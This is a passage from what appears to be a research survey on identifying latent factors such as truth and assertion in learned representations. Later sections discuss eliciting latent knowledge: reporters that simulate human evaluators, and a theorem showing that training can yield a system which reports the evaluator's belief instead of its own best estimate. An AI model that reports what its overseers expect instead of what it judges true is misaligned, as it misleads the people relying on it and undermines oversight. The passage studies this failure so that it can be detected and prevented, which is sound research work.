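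They assume that the mixing function is smooth and invertible, that every combination of factor values can occur, and that each part of the style sometimes changes. The learner must also know how many content variables there are. One version of the theorem covers any smooth encoder g that minimizes

E[‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²] − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two versions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. The first term makes the representations of a pair agree. The second stops the encoder from giving the same output for every picture. The resulting representation contains all the information about the content and none that comes from the style alone, but it may mix the content variables with one another in any invertible way.

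*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) relaxes the assumptions for data that come from several sources instead of in pairs. It does not require the latent variables to be statistically independent or to influence separate features, but it still assumes that at least two sources differ enough in style to remain distinguishable when the content is the same.

Whether this method can separate truth from assertion depends on what the alterations leave unchanged. Paraphrasing, the obvious way to alter a text, preserves the assertion. If somebody rewrites "this compound is safe" in a hundred tones of voice, every version still makes the same claim, so the method would isolate the assertion as the content. To isolate the fact instead, the learner needs pairs in which the fact stays the same and the assertion changes.

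Editing a text to produce such a pair requires knowing how slant shows up in text. In the ten-feature text, where the tenth feature depends only on slant, lowering the nine measures of alarm by 1 gives exactly what the same writer would have produced about a compound whose toxicity is lower by 1. The edit has changed the fact and not the slant, although it seems to make the writer less alarmist. To imitate a less alarmist writer, the editor would have to lower all ten features.

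Something similar happened with images. When von Kügelgen and colleagues re-rendered a scene with only the object rotated, the learned content identified the type of object with a score of 1.00. When they rotated the finished picture instead, the score fell to 0.33. They conclude that it can be difficult to design alterations that leave a particular factor unchanged.

### Interventions on the hidden variables

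Causal theory distinguishes passive observation, interventions that change a variable, and counterfactual pairs that show the same case with and without a change. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) groups the field's methods by which of these they use. Methods that rely on metadata use passive observation. Altered pictures are counterfactual pairs, as are the data in a theorem from *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022).

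Brehmer and colleagues extend the result on unannotated pairs from independent factors to variables that cause one another. Their learner receives pairs of observations from before and after an intervention on a randomly chosen variable, with no label for which variable it was. Each intervention must be *perfect*, meaning that it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Every variable must be continuous and must be intervened on in some of the pairs. Under these conditions, the data determine the variables and the causal graph, except for the variables' names and a separate rescaling of each.

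This theorem covers dependent variables such as truth and assertion, which ordinary disentanglement cannot treat as separate factors. Changing the fact or the slant may change the assertion, but giving the speaker a script changes the assertion without changing either. But the theorem assumes that each observation determines every variable. If a script fixes what the speaker says, the text no longer depends on the compound's toxicity and cannot reveal it. The record would have to include something else that depends on the fact, such as an instrument reading.

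The theorem also allows a latent's values to be reversed. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that records which dominoes are standing counts as equivalent to one that records which have fallen. Reversing a truth latent in the same way swaps true and false, which gives the mirror model again.

In a simulation with a robot arm and connected lights, the method scored 0.97 on disentanglement, compared with 0.34 for a similar method that assumed independent factors. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which suggests it would also have difficulty with yes/no claims. Its results worsened beyond about ten variables, and Brehmer and colleagues call the setting "currently far from practical".

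Ahuja and colleagues do not use pairs. Their learner has ordinary data plus a batch in which one latent variable is fixed at an unknown value. They assume that the mixing function is a one-to-one polynomial and that the other variables vary freely within the batch. They train the learner to find a coordinate that stays constant across the batch, and they prove that this coordinate equals the fixed variable up to shift and scale. The proof requires no assumptions about how the variables depend on one another.

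In the ten-feature text, t is the same in every report in a batch about one compound. The only combination of features that stays constant across the batch is a measure of alarm minus the tenth feature, and this difference equals t. Archives contain many such batches, and Ahuja and colleagues explicitly allow the learner to select them from existing data. But if all the reports repeat the same handbook error c, the constant combination equals t + c.

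A better batch would consist of reports about many compounds that a laboratory found to be equally toxic, so that the handbook's errors vary while the toxicity stays the same. If the text also shows the handbook error separately, for example by citing a faulty edition, the learner can subtract it and recover t. If the text shows only t + c and s, no combination of them stays constant, so the learner at least finds out that the text is not enough to recover t.

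One batch per variable is enough when the mixing is polynomial, and the average correlation with the true variables was at least 0.95 in experiments with such mixing. For images, which do not satisfy the polynomial assumption, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.43 with one batch per variable and between 0.77 and 0.88 with five. When interventions only weaken a variable's dependence on its causes, the guarantee is also weaker, and the recovered coordinate may mix several variables.

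| Method | What the learner sees | Main assumptions | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable VAE | Single observations with metadata | Factors independent given the metadata, and nk + 1 sufficiently different values | Order, and a separate transformation of each factor |
| Content and style | Pairs that share their content | Every part of the style sometimes changes | Any invertible mixing within the content |
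| Interventions in pairs | The same case before and after an intervention | Continuous variables, and perfect interventions on each | Order, and a separate rescaling of each variable |
| Interventions in batches | Ordinary data plus a batch with one variable fixed | Polynomial mixing, and free variation of the others within the batch | Shift and scale of the fixed variable |

All four methods also assume that, apart from noise, the observation determines every latent variable.

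### Changing the speaker

To separate truth from slant, one would change a speaker's incentive, audience or persona while keeping the fact the same. Archives contain some such changes. A company may describe a compound differently in a press release and an internal memo, and a scientist may write differently about it after leaving the company. These pairs don't have to be random samples, because von Kügelgen and colleagues allow style to depend on content. But any slant that never changes, such as a national prejudice both documents share, would count as content.

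Archives also leave things out. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the hidden steps behind written solutions to reasoning problems. It shows that a learner can recover discrete latent variables from such text, up to the names of their values, if each value leaves a recognizable mark and other conditions hold. It also shows that training on a limited selection of solutions cannot determine anything that depends on the missing ones. By the same argument, if an archive has no frank memo about a dangerous product, adding more press releases won't reveal what such a memo would have contained.

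Language models can simulate the missing speakers. A designer can invent a compound, stipulate its toxicity, and have a model describe it as a manufacturer, a regulator and a worried parent would. The toxicity is the same for all three descriptions because the designer set it. But the learner then picks up the slants of the simulated speakers, which may differ from those of real ones. If simulated manufacturers understate toxicity by 1 on average and real ones by 2, a learner that corrects for the simulated slant will still underestimate toxicity by 1 on average when it relies on real manufacturers.

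An experiment with real people avoids this problem. Researchers could give chemists the same test results and pay some, chosen at random, to write an accurate summary and the others to write one that reassures customers. Nobody would need to know whether the compound is toxic. The main advantage of changing the speaker rather than the fact is that it works even for questions nobody can check.

Paying chemists differently changes what they write, but not what they believe. If they all misread the test in the same way, both their mistake and the truth stay the same when their pay changes, so changing their pay can't distinguish the two. Changes to incentives, audiences and personas can therefore separate what speakers believe from what they say, but not from what is true.

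### Changing the fact

Separating belief from truth requires cases where the fact changes but the speaker stays the same. Archives contain many such cases for facts that change over time. The same weather service reports both sun and rain, and the same financial newspaper reports both rising and falling prices. A molecule's toxicity doesn't change, so an archive can only contain the same writer's reports on different compounds, which also differ in smell, price and the errors in their handbook entries.

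A simulation can change the toxicity of an invented compound and nothing else, but it still needs a rule for how simulated speakers get information about that toxicity. If the rule gives every speaker the correct value, the training data will contain no errors shared across speakers, and the learner will have no basis for predicting such errors in real text.

In a real experiment, researchers could randomly add a poison to half of a set of coded samples, send them all to a laboratory, and compare its reports on the two halves. Since the laboratory doesn't know which samples contain the poison, its incentives and habits are the same for both halves. If it reports "toxic" equally often for both, its reports carry no information about the poison, even if the laboratory is sincere.

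But researchers who add the poison know which samples are toxic, so their records are truth labels. Intervening on the fact, unlike intervening on the speaker, therefore doesn't avoid the need for labels. It is also possible only when someone can change the fact, which rules out claims about history.

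## What if most of what is said is true, and text does not settle the rest?

Real-world statements violate the assumptions of the positive theorems in two ways. First, if people mostly say true things, few examples distinguish what is true from what was said. Second, when a statement is false, the text may contain no sign of it.

Suppose truth and assertion agree on 95 percent of 10,000 claims. Only the other 500 claims can distinguish a latent that encodes truth from one that encodes assertion. On a test of all 10,000 claims, the assertion latent detects truth with 95 percent accuracy. A truth latent that gets a random 6 percent of claims wrong scores lower, at 94 percent.

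Wang and Jordan (2021) found something similar with product reviews in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. They added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" to positive reviews at random, which gave these words a correlation of about 0.9 with a good rating. An ordinary classifier then ranked them among the most informative words. In a related test on Kindle reviews, the ordinary classifier scored 85 percent on data like the training set, compared with 62 percent for their own method. On a test set with different correlations, the classifier scored 47 percent and their method scored 57 percent.

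### Learning from correlated factors

If half of all claims are true and errors are equally common in both directions, 95 percent agreement also amounts to a correlation of 0.9. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 image models to see what correlated factors do to disentanglement. They chose a pair of factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, and drew their values with probability

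p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2σ²))

where α puts both factors on the same scale. A small σ keeps nearly all images close to a line on which the two factors rise together.

Their Proposition 1 concerns models that treat the latent variables as independent, as most variational autoencoders do. If the true factors are correlated, such a model can reproduce the data perfectly only if its latent variables are entangled, because a disentangled model would produce rare combinations of the factors too often. In the 2019 theorem, the true factors fit the data as well as false ones do, but here they fit worse. A model that allows for correlation avoids this problem, but the argument by Khemakhem and colleagues then applies, and true and false factors again fit equally well.

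The 2,880 models in the experiments used the same six unsupervised methods as the 2019 study. The table shows entanglement scores for the correlated pair of factors, with the median for the other pairs in parentheses. Higher scores mean the factors were harder to separate.

| Data set | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
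| dSprites | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal it.

When two factors were strongly correlated, one latent variable typically tracked how they rose and fell together, and another tracked the small departures from that pattern. If truth and assertion have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the first variable would be their sum, which has a correlation of 0.97 with each. The second would be their difference, which accounts for only 5 percent of the total variance. A heavily penalized network would therefore drop the information about where truth and assertion differ first.

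One of the entangled models could still reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and it encoded them where a straight extension of the training pattern would put them. A model of text might likewise have a sensible place for a true claim that everyone denies, even though neither of its axes represents truth.

Träuble and colleagues tested two remedies. The first used labels for the two correlated factors to fit a linear correction to the trained model. With 100 labels, the entanglement score on Shapes3D at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The correction failed when the correlated factors were spread over more than two latent variables or had no natural order, as with colors. The second remedy trained the model on pairs of images that differ in a single factor. This often gave perfect disentanglement,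 even though a correlated factor could change only slightly within a pair.

These remedies may work less well for yes/no claims. At σ = 0.2, most images still depart a little from the line, so most provide some evidence about the two factors. A yes/no claim either matches the assertion or doesn't, and the 95 percent that match provide no such evidence.

### Possible combinations instead of independence

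Another response to correlation is to stop requiring independence. Wang and Jordan call factors disentangled if they do not cause one another, and allow a hidden common cause to make them correlate. As long as the common cause doesn't rule out any value of any factor, they prove that the factors have *independent support*:

supp(Z₁, …, Z_d) = supp(Z₁) × … × supp(Z_d)

The support is the set of values that can occur, so this means that factors must combine freely. Simon and colleagues also use this requirement. If two such factors have upper and lower limits, their scatter plot fills a rectangle, though perhaps unevenly. The exceptions can be arbitrarily rare, provided they occur.

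Wang and Jordan turn this into a score. They rescale each latent variable to run from 0 to 1 and find the point in the resulting square (or cube) that lies farthest from any combination that occurs. The score is the distance from that point to the nearest such combination, and 0 is best.

In the toxicity example, the right pair gets the lowest, and therefore best, score. Suppose toxicity t and slant s each range from 0 to 1 and may be correlated, as long as every combination remains possible. The pair (t, s) scores 0. The pair of toxicity and assertion scores 0.45, because even the most soothing writer cannot make the most toxic compound sound completely safe. The rotated pair (u, w) scores 0.35.

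A score of 0 does not by itself guarantee that the factors are the true ones. Wang and Jordan's identifiability theorem needs further conditions, some added after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version. Ahuja and colleagues say their results on interventions also theoretically support the criterion.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, apply the same idea to two latent variables at a time, since no realistic data set contains every combination of many factors. They trained more than 20,000 models. These are median disentanglement scores on Shapes3D, out of 100:

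| Training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with the support criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One correlated pair | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two correlated pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three correlated pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The criterion helped in every row, but the scores still fell by almost half as more pairs became correlated. Roth and colleagues also say that their method relies on the inductive bias of autoencoders, which led to collapse in the ten-feature text. A newer method, from *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), held up better in a small test, with reported scores of 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs, averaged over three runs. It looks for factors that the model can recombine into valid images, so it doesn't penalize correlation.

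Independent support does not help with yes/no claims. Truth and assertion can occur in all four combinations, but so can assertion and correctness (whether the assertion is right), and so can truth and correctness, so all three pairs score 0. With graded factors, the criterion can also reject the right pair. For example, if no manufacturer ever writes frankly about a highly toxic product of its own, and nobody else writes about it, the corner of the square for frank writing about highly toxic products is empty, and toxicity and slant fail the test.

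### Correlated concepts in language models

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly concepts correlated in text. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To control the correlation between positive sentiment and science, they repeated sentences that were both positive and about science. They then looked for the concepts in the internal activity of two existing language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

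Mueller and colleagues compared linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with labels, to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The probes were the most accurate up to a correlation of 0.9 between concepts, but their accuracy began to decline above 0.5. The accuracy of one kind of sparse autoencoder remained steady up to complete correlation. This kind learns from the difference in activity between two sentences and assumes that few concepts change from one to the other. Mueller and colleagues note that without an assumption like this, no method can be expected to separate two completely correlated concepts. In theory, a couple of exceptions to the correlation are enough to separate them.

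Detecting a concept in the model was easier than changing it. When Mueller and colleagues amplified the feature that best matched a concept, other concepts changed too. For Gemma and the pair-trained autoencoder, the effect on the intended concept averaged only 0.36 times the combined effect on the others when the correlation in the autoencoder's training data was 0.9, and 0.37 times when it was 0.1. That correlation was therefore not the main cause. A latent variable that detects truth accurately might still not work for changing truth while keeping assertion the same.

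Truth and assertion are probably harder to separate than the detection results suggest. The language models had already learned about sentiment and science from ordinary text, where the two occur in all kinds of combinations, and only the probes and autoencoders were trained on the correlated sentences. Truth and assertion, however, are already correlated in the text used to train the language model.

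### When two worlds produce the same text

The other broken assumption is recoverability. Most guarantees require the observation x to determine its factors z, so H(z | x) = 0, where H is the entropy that remains in z once x is known. A statement can fail this requirement, as in the earlier example of the laboratory that misread its assay.

In the one-source example, a claim that the source calls true is true with probability 0.79. The average uncertainty about a claim falls from 0.88 bits before the source speaks to 0.43 bits afterwards. More computation cannot reduce it below that, because the missing information isn't in the text.

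More text can reveal how reliable the sources are without settling individual claims. Suppose three sources err independently, each is right 90 percent of the time, and 30 percent of claims are true, as before. With unlimited data, their pattern of agreement determines all these percentages exactly, but the sources still split two to one on 27 percent of claims. When two say "true" and one says "false", one "true" cancels the "false", and the probability that the claim is true is 0.79 again. Even a fully identified model therefore provides a posterior probability, not a truth value.

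A learner that has to give a definite answer may collapse for this reason alone. If the only text is a single "true" or "false", every yes/no variable computed from it is a constant, the assertion, or its reverse, and none of these is the truth. A truth latent for such text must be able to take values like 0.79.

Some theories of language models drop the assumption of recoverability. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete hidden concepts generate text, that different concepts can generate the same sentence, and that some, like a speaker's intent, may leave no visible trace. They show that when a network learns to predict the next word, its internal representation of a context x is approximately

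f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

Here c is the combination of hidden concepts, the cᵢ are its possible values, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. The representation therefore encodes probabilities of concepts, which a truth latent must do when the text does not settle the fact.

But the approximation is worst in those cases. The error is zero when the context and the next word determine the concepts, and the proof guarantees a small error only when they nearly do. Liu and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by ε, the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong. If a claim has a 0.79 probability of being true, ε is at least 0.21.

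In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to split such a representation into the probabilities of individual concepts. They likewise assume that H(z | x) is close to zero. Many ways of splitting the representation fit equally well, so their result again depends on an inductive bias, in this case a preference for solutions in which few concepts are active at once.

None of these papers discusses truth and assertion, but their conditions suit the assertion much better. The text states the assertion outright, so given the text, the assertion has about zero entropy, while the truth may have substantial entropy. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related distinction between "core concepts", which the context fixes in its model, and other concepts, which have to be inferred from how concepts usually go together. The assertion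 would be a core concept, and the truth would be one of the others.

### Views that show only part of the world

Several incomplete observations of the same case can sometimes make up for what each one lacks. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test. Each of these views depends on only some of the latent variables, which may cause one another. The paper proves that a learner can recover the block of variables shared by any set of views, although it may mix the variables within that block.

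This suggests a way to separate the truth from a widely shared error. A manufacturer's leaflet might depend on toxicity t, an error c in the standard handbook, and the manufacturer's slant. A newspaper article would also depend on t and c, so comparing it with the leaflet cannot separate t from c, as with the earlier pairs of texts. An instrument record from a toxicity test depends on t and the instrument's quirks, but not on the handbook, so it shares only t with the leaflet.

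However, the theorem requires each view to determine every latent variable it depends on, though a view need not depend on all of them. If the leaflet's wording reflects only the sum of toxicity, handbook error and slant, the theorem does not apply. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes a related result that doesn't need several views of each case and allows different variables to be missing from different observations, but it requires linear mixing.

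Random noise is easier to handle than shared error. The theorem behind the identifiable VAE allows noise that is added to the observation, although the data then identify the model and not the exact factors behind each text. Averaging several reports helps estimate those factors. Suppose toxicity has variance 1 and each report equals toxicity plus an independent error, also of variance 1, all normally distributed. After nine reports, the remaining variance in toxicity is 0.10, and it approaches zero as reports accumulate. If the reports also share an error with variance 0.25, the remaining variance is 0.27 after nine reports and never falls below 0.20.

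### Which claims are worth checking?

A few labels on exceptions can be better evidence of which latent is truth than thousands on ordinary claims, because truth and assertion differ only on exceptions. Suppose labels are right 95 percent of the time and their errors are random. On an exception, a label that matches the truth favors the truth latent by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Three such labels make the odds 6,859 to 1, while labels for all 9,500 ordinary claims would leave the odds unchanged. Finding three exceptions by random checking takes 60 labels on average.

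Systematic mistakes can destroy this advantage even when they are rare. Suppose labelers get every ordinary claim right but believe the assertion in half of the exceptions. Their labels are 97.5 percent correct, which is better than before. But the truth latent and the assertion latent both match 97.5 percent of the labels, so we cannot tell them apart from the labels.

Exceptions are hard to find because recognizing one requires knowing the truth, but disagreement between sources is a useful clue. In the example with three sources, the majority is wrong on 2.8 percent of all claims but on 10 percent of those that split the sources. Checking only split claims therefore finds errors more than three times as often as checking claims at random, though it misses any error that all the sources share.

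A collection of exceptions shouldn't replace ordinary data. If half the training claims were exceptions, a learner could infer that assertions carry no information about the truth, and its probabilities would be wrong for ordinary text. It needs the exceptions to find the right variable and a representative sample to estimate how reliable each source is.

The kind of exception also matters. Suppose the 500 exceptions are popular misconceptions, and experts share only 20 of them while being right about all 9,500 ordinary claims. All 500 exceptions count against a latent that encodes popular opinion, but only those 20 count against one that encodes expert opinion. The most valuable exceptions are therefore those where the most reliable sources were wrong, such as retracted findings and corrected handbook entries.

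## Does correct feedback on checkable questions settle the uncheckable ones?

Correct feedback on questions people can check doesn't ensure that a system will answer the others accurately. Wherever the checkers are right, the true answer is also the one they believe, so the feedback rewards a system equally for reporting what is true and for reporting what the checkers believe. Developers might still give feedback only on checkable questions and hope for the same accuracy on the rest, because people are least able to label the claims most worth labeling, those on which even the best sources were wrong.

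### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some plans protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and people who watch the predicted video can't always tell the difference. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage so accurately. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts.

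Suppose the developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple plans that people fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks where the diamond is.
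- The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

If the human labels contain no errors, the two reporters have the same training loss. If there are errors, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces them. When a plan fools people, only the translator reports the theft.

A model of text about chemicals can fail in the same way. Its truth latent may have the right values while its answers come from a different variable, such as what a reader of the text would conclude. This is also a form of collapse, but it occurs in the reporter rather than the world model.

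### Honesty in a causal diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, turns this argument into a theorem. It describes training with a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph whose variables are chance variables for the state of the world, decisions, and a utility that scores the decisions. A variable is *observable* for a decision if an arrow runs from it to that decision, which means the decision-maker can see it. All other variables are latent for that decision.

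The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather and receives a report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, but the report doesn't include it. The graph has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because developers can't reward a system for matching something they haven't observed.

A change in conditions, such as a move to a hotter country, replaces the distribution of one or more variables. A system is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward on each of them. For example, if the reward depends on the real wind, a robustly capable system that learns the wind gauge has jammed at zero stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other information.

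An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable value according to the system's own world model. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 percent accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that isn't truthful, because he lacks information. So will a referee who wrongly believes that his perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes, because his model is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if a system's observations determine the true value, its honest and truthful answers are the same once it is capable enough.

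Statements often fail this last condition. When the source in the one-source example calls a claim true, the honest answer is "true", even though it will be wrong 21 percent of the time. An honest answer in this sense is also the same whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99, whereas Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to return the probability itself. *Proper scoring rules* reward forecasters most for reporting their real probabilities, but they require the actual outcome, so they don't work for questions that nobody can check.

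### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, rewards come from an *evaluator*, which may be a person or a mechanism. The evaluator sees some of the variables, forms a best guess, and gives a reward of 1 to an answer that matches it and 0 to any other. A system that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*. Theorem 5.2 has three conditions:

- The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
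- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make mistakes on some other distribution.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between systems that are robustly capable on the training distributions. This means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

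Suppose the evaluator in the weather example doesn't see the wind speed. Suppose also, to use an invented figure, that 95 percent of hot, dry days in the training countries are sunny, whatever the wind. The evaluator then guesses "sunny" on those days, which is also the best guess for a system that sees the wind. The evaluator is wrong on 5 percent of those days, but the proof counts a mistake only when the two best guesses differ.

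In a hypothetical desert, 30 percent of hot, dry days are windy, and dust leaves only 20 percent of those windy days sunny. As before, 95 percent of the calm ones are sunny. This means 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5 percent of hot, dry days are sunny, so the evaluator's best guess is still "sunny". But for a system that sees the wind, the best guess on the windy days is "not sunny".

The proof compares two utility functions. The first, U, gives 1 to the most probable value of sunshine given everything the system sees. The second, Ũ, gives 1 to whatever the evaluator would say. On the training distributions, both reward the same answers, so a system optimal for one is optimal for the other. A system that has a correct world model and maximizes Ũ on every distribution is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. In the desert, this system answers "sunny"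 on windy days and is wrong 80 percent of the time, even though its own model gives sunshine a probability of only 20 percent.

A second result, Theorem 5.1, covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If systems can predict those mistakes, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the desert had been part of the training data, the honest answer on windy days would have earned no reward. Random mistakes are less harmful, as with the image and toxicity labels.

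### How much does the theorem rule out?

The conclusion follows mostly from the condition of indifference, under which a strategy may produce any system that performs perfectly in training. If the simulator performs perfectly in training, the strategy may produce it. The useful part of the proof shows that the simulator does perform perfectly, even with flawless feedback and a correct world model.

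The paper's abstract applies the result to every feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour", which is broader than the formal theorem. A training algorithm might use only behavior and still favor honest systems, because the networks that implement them are easier to find. If the developers knew this, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that training won't produce a simulator. The phrase "may produce" would be accurate whether a simulator appeared in half of all training runs or in one out of a million. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that inspect the system's internal workings.

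In another respect, the real problem is harder than the theorem's version. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. According to *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

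Although the theorem is about "agents", Friedl and colleagues say it also applies to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. This is plausible because the proof requires only a rule that produces answers under different conditions. A Predictor with no goals could still return the evaluator's opinion. Bengio and colleagues claim to need only a partial solution to ELK. The theorem applies to their design only if its training is indifferent in the sense above.

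Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related result in which the goal is known but the world model isn't. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Two world models fit everything observed so far, including success rates of 40 percent for the first treatment and 60 percent for the second. For patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, one model implies success rates of 20 and 80 percent, and the other implies 80 and 40 percent. Observers who don't know which model the system uses can't predict which treatment it will choose for these patients. In other cases, past behavior rules out some decisions, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this.

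### Comparison with the 2019 theorem

Friedl and colleagues do not discuss the 2019 theorem, but their result is similar in form because in both, a wrong solution does exactly as well in training as the right one.

| | 2019 theorem | 2026 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner gets | Observations without labels | Correct feedback on some questions |
| Right solution | The true factors | The system's own best guess |
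| False solution | A blend of all the factors | The evaluator's best guess |
| What is equal | Likelihood of the observations | Reward on the training distributions |
| Variables | Continuous and independent | Discrete, possibly dependent |
| Conclusion | No method works for arbitrary generative models | An indifferent strategy may produce the false solution |

Unlike the 2019 theorem, the 2026 theorem covers yes/no claims and allows the truth and the evaluator's opinion to depend on each other.

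Some false solutions are easier to rule out with labels than others. In the toxicity example, the false factor u = (t + s)/√2 differs from the toxicity t in almost every text, so a few correct measurements rule it out. The evaluator's opinion differs from the truth only where the evaluator is wrong, and the training data contain no such case. Labels on checkable questions can therefore solve the 2019 problem without solving the 2026 one.

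Under the 2019 theorem, the world model itself may contain the wrong factors, whereas the false solution in the 2026 theorem has a correct world model but reports the wrong variable from it. So even a world model with a perfect truth latent needs a further guarantee that its answers come from that latent.

### Preferences among solutions

A learner that prefers some solutions to others could break the tie. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalizing complexity. This could favor the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning does not, in which case the simulator would be simpler for a large enough predictor. A system trained on human text may not favor the translator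 even before the predictor grows large, because it already has to model what people would say, and its reporter could read that off as easily as the truth.

Christiano and colleagues think a penalty on computation time is more promising. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, but the simulator has to work through the evidence as a person would. They leave open whether the training questions are hard enough for this to give the translator an advantage.

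Preferences that language models already have can also help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training a model without human labels. On one task at which models are much better than people, the method reached 80 percent accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60 percent. It failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because that rule was not part of the model's existing concept of a good poem. The method therefore depends on the right concept already being prominent in the model.

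Truth isn't always the concept most salient to a model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that learn from easy questions or from no labels at all. One method learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger and then had to pick out correct solutions to math problems. When the researchers added distracting features, such as a character who agrees with one of the solutions, performance got worse if the feature was very salient to the model. No method was reliable. Such experiments can estimate how often a method goes wrong, but only on questions whose answers the researchers know.

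*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model how reliable its feedback is. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator, and after training the developers ask for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. In the first experiment, every training response had a political slant, which the prompt named. When the researchers then asked for unbiased responses, the model was even-handed in 64.8 percent of cases, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without these descriptions. But the model had scored 82.0 percent before it was trained on the slanted responses.

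In the second experiment, the model judged users' answers to addition problems. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the prompt then described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, accuracy averaged 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for training without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not show this improvement. The test was also easier than the ELK problem because some of the training feedback favored truth over agreement. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than accepting it. Even a model that responds well to such descriptions might report what people would expect an ideal evaluator to say instead of what is true.

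### Labels from beyond the evaluator's reach

Another way to break the tie is to get labels for questions the evaluator can't answer. In the diamond example, a person could operate the security system, tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and label the result. Suppose the software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one that the observers don't think of. A reporter that simulates the observers gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right. This second reporter fails only when the system exploits something that no human understands.

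*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. If someone who sees only a model's output could have written the training labels, the model can most easily fit them by simulating that person. The method therefore gets its labels from another model, which is given both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and told which set produced each response.

For chemicals, a laboratory can provide such labels. Suppose toxicologists judge all well-known compounds correctly but are wrong about one new compound in ten. If a laboratory tests 50 new compounds, a system that simulates the toxicologists has only about a 0.5 percent chance of matching every result. A system that predicts the laboratory's results will match them all, including any that are misleading. For example, if the laboratory tests on rats and some compounds harm people but not rats, its labels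 can't separate "toxic to people" from "toxic in this test". The theorem still applies, because the laboratory has replaced the toxicologists as the evaluator.

### Access to the system's internals

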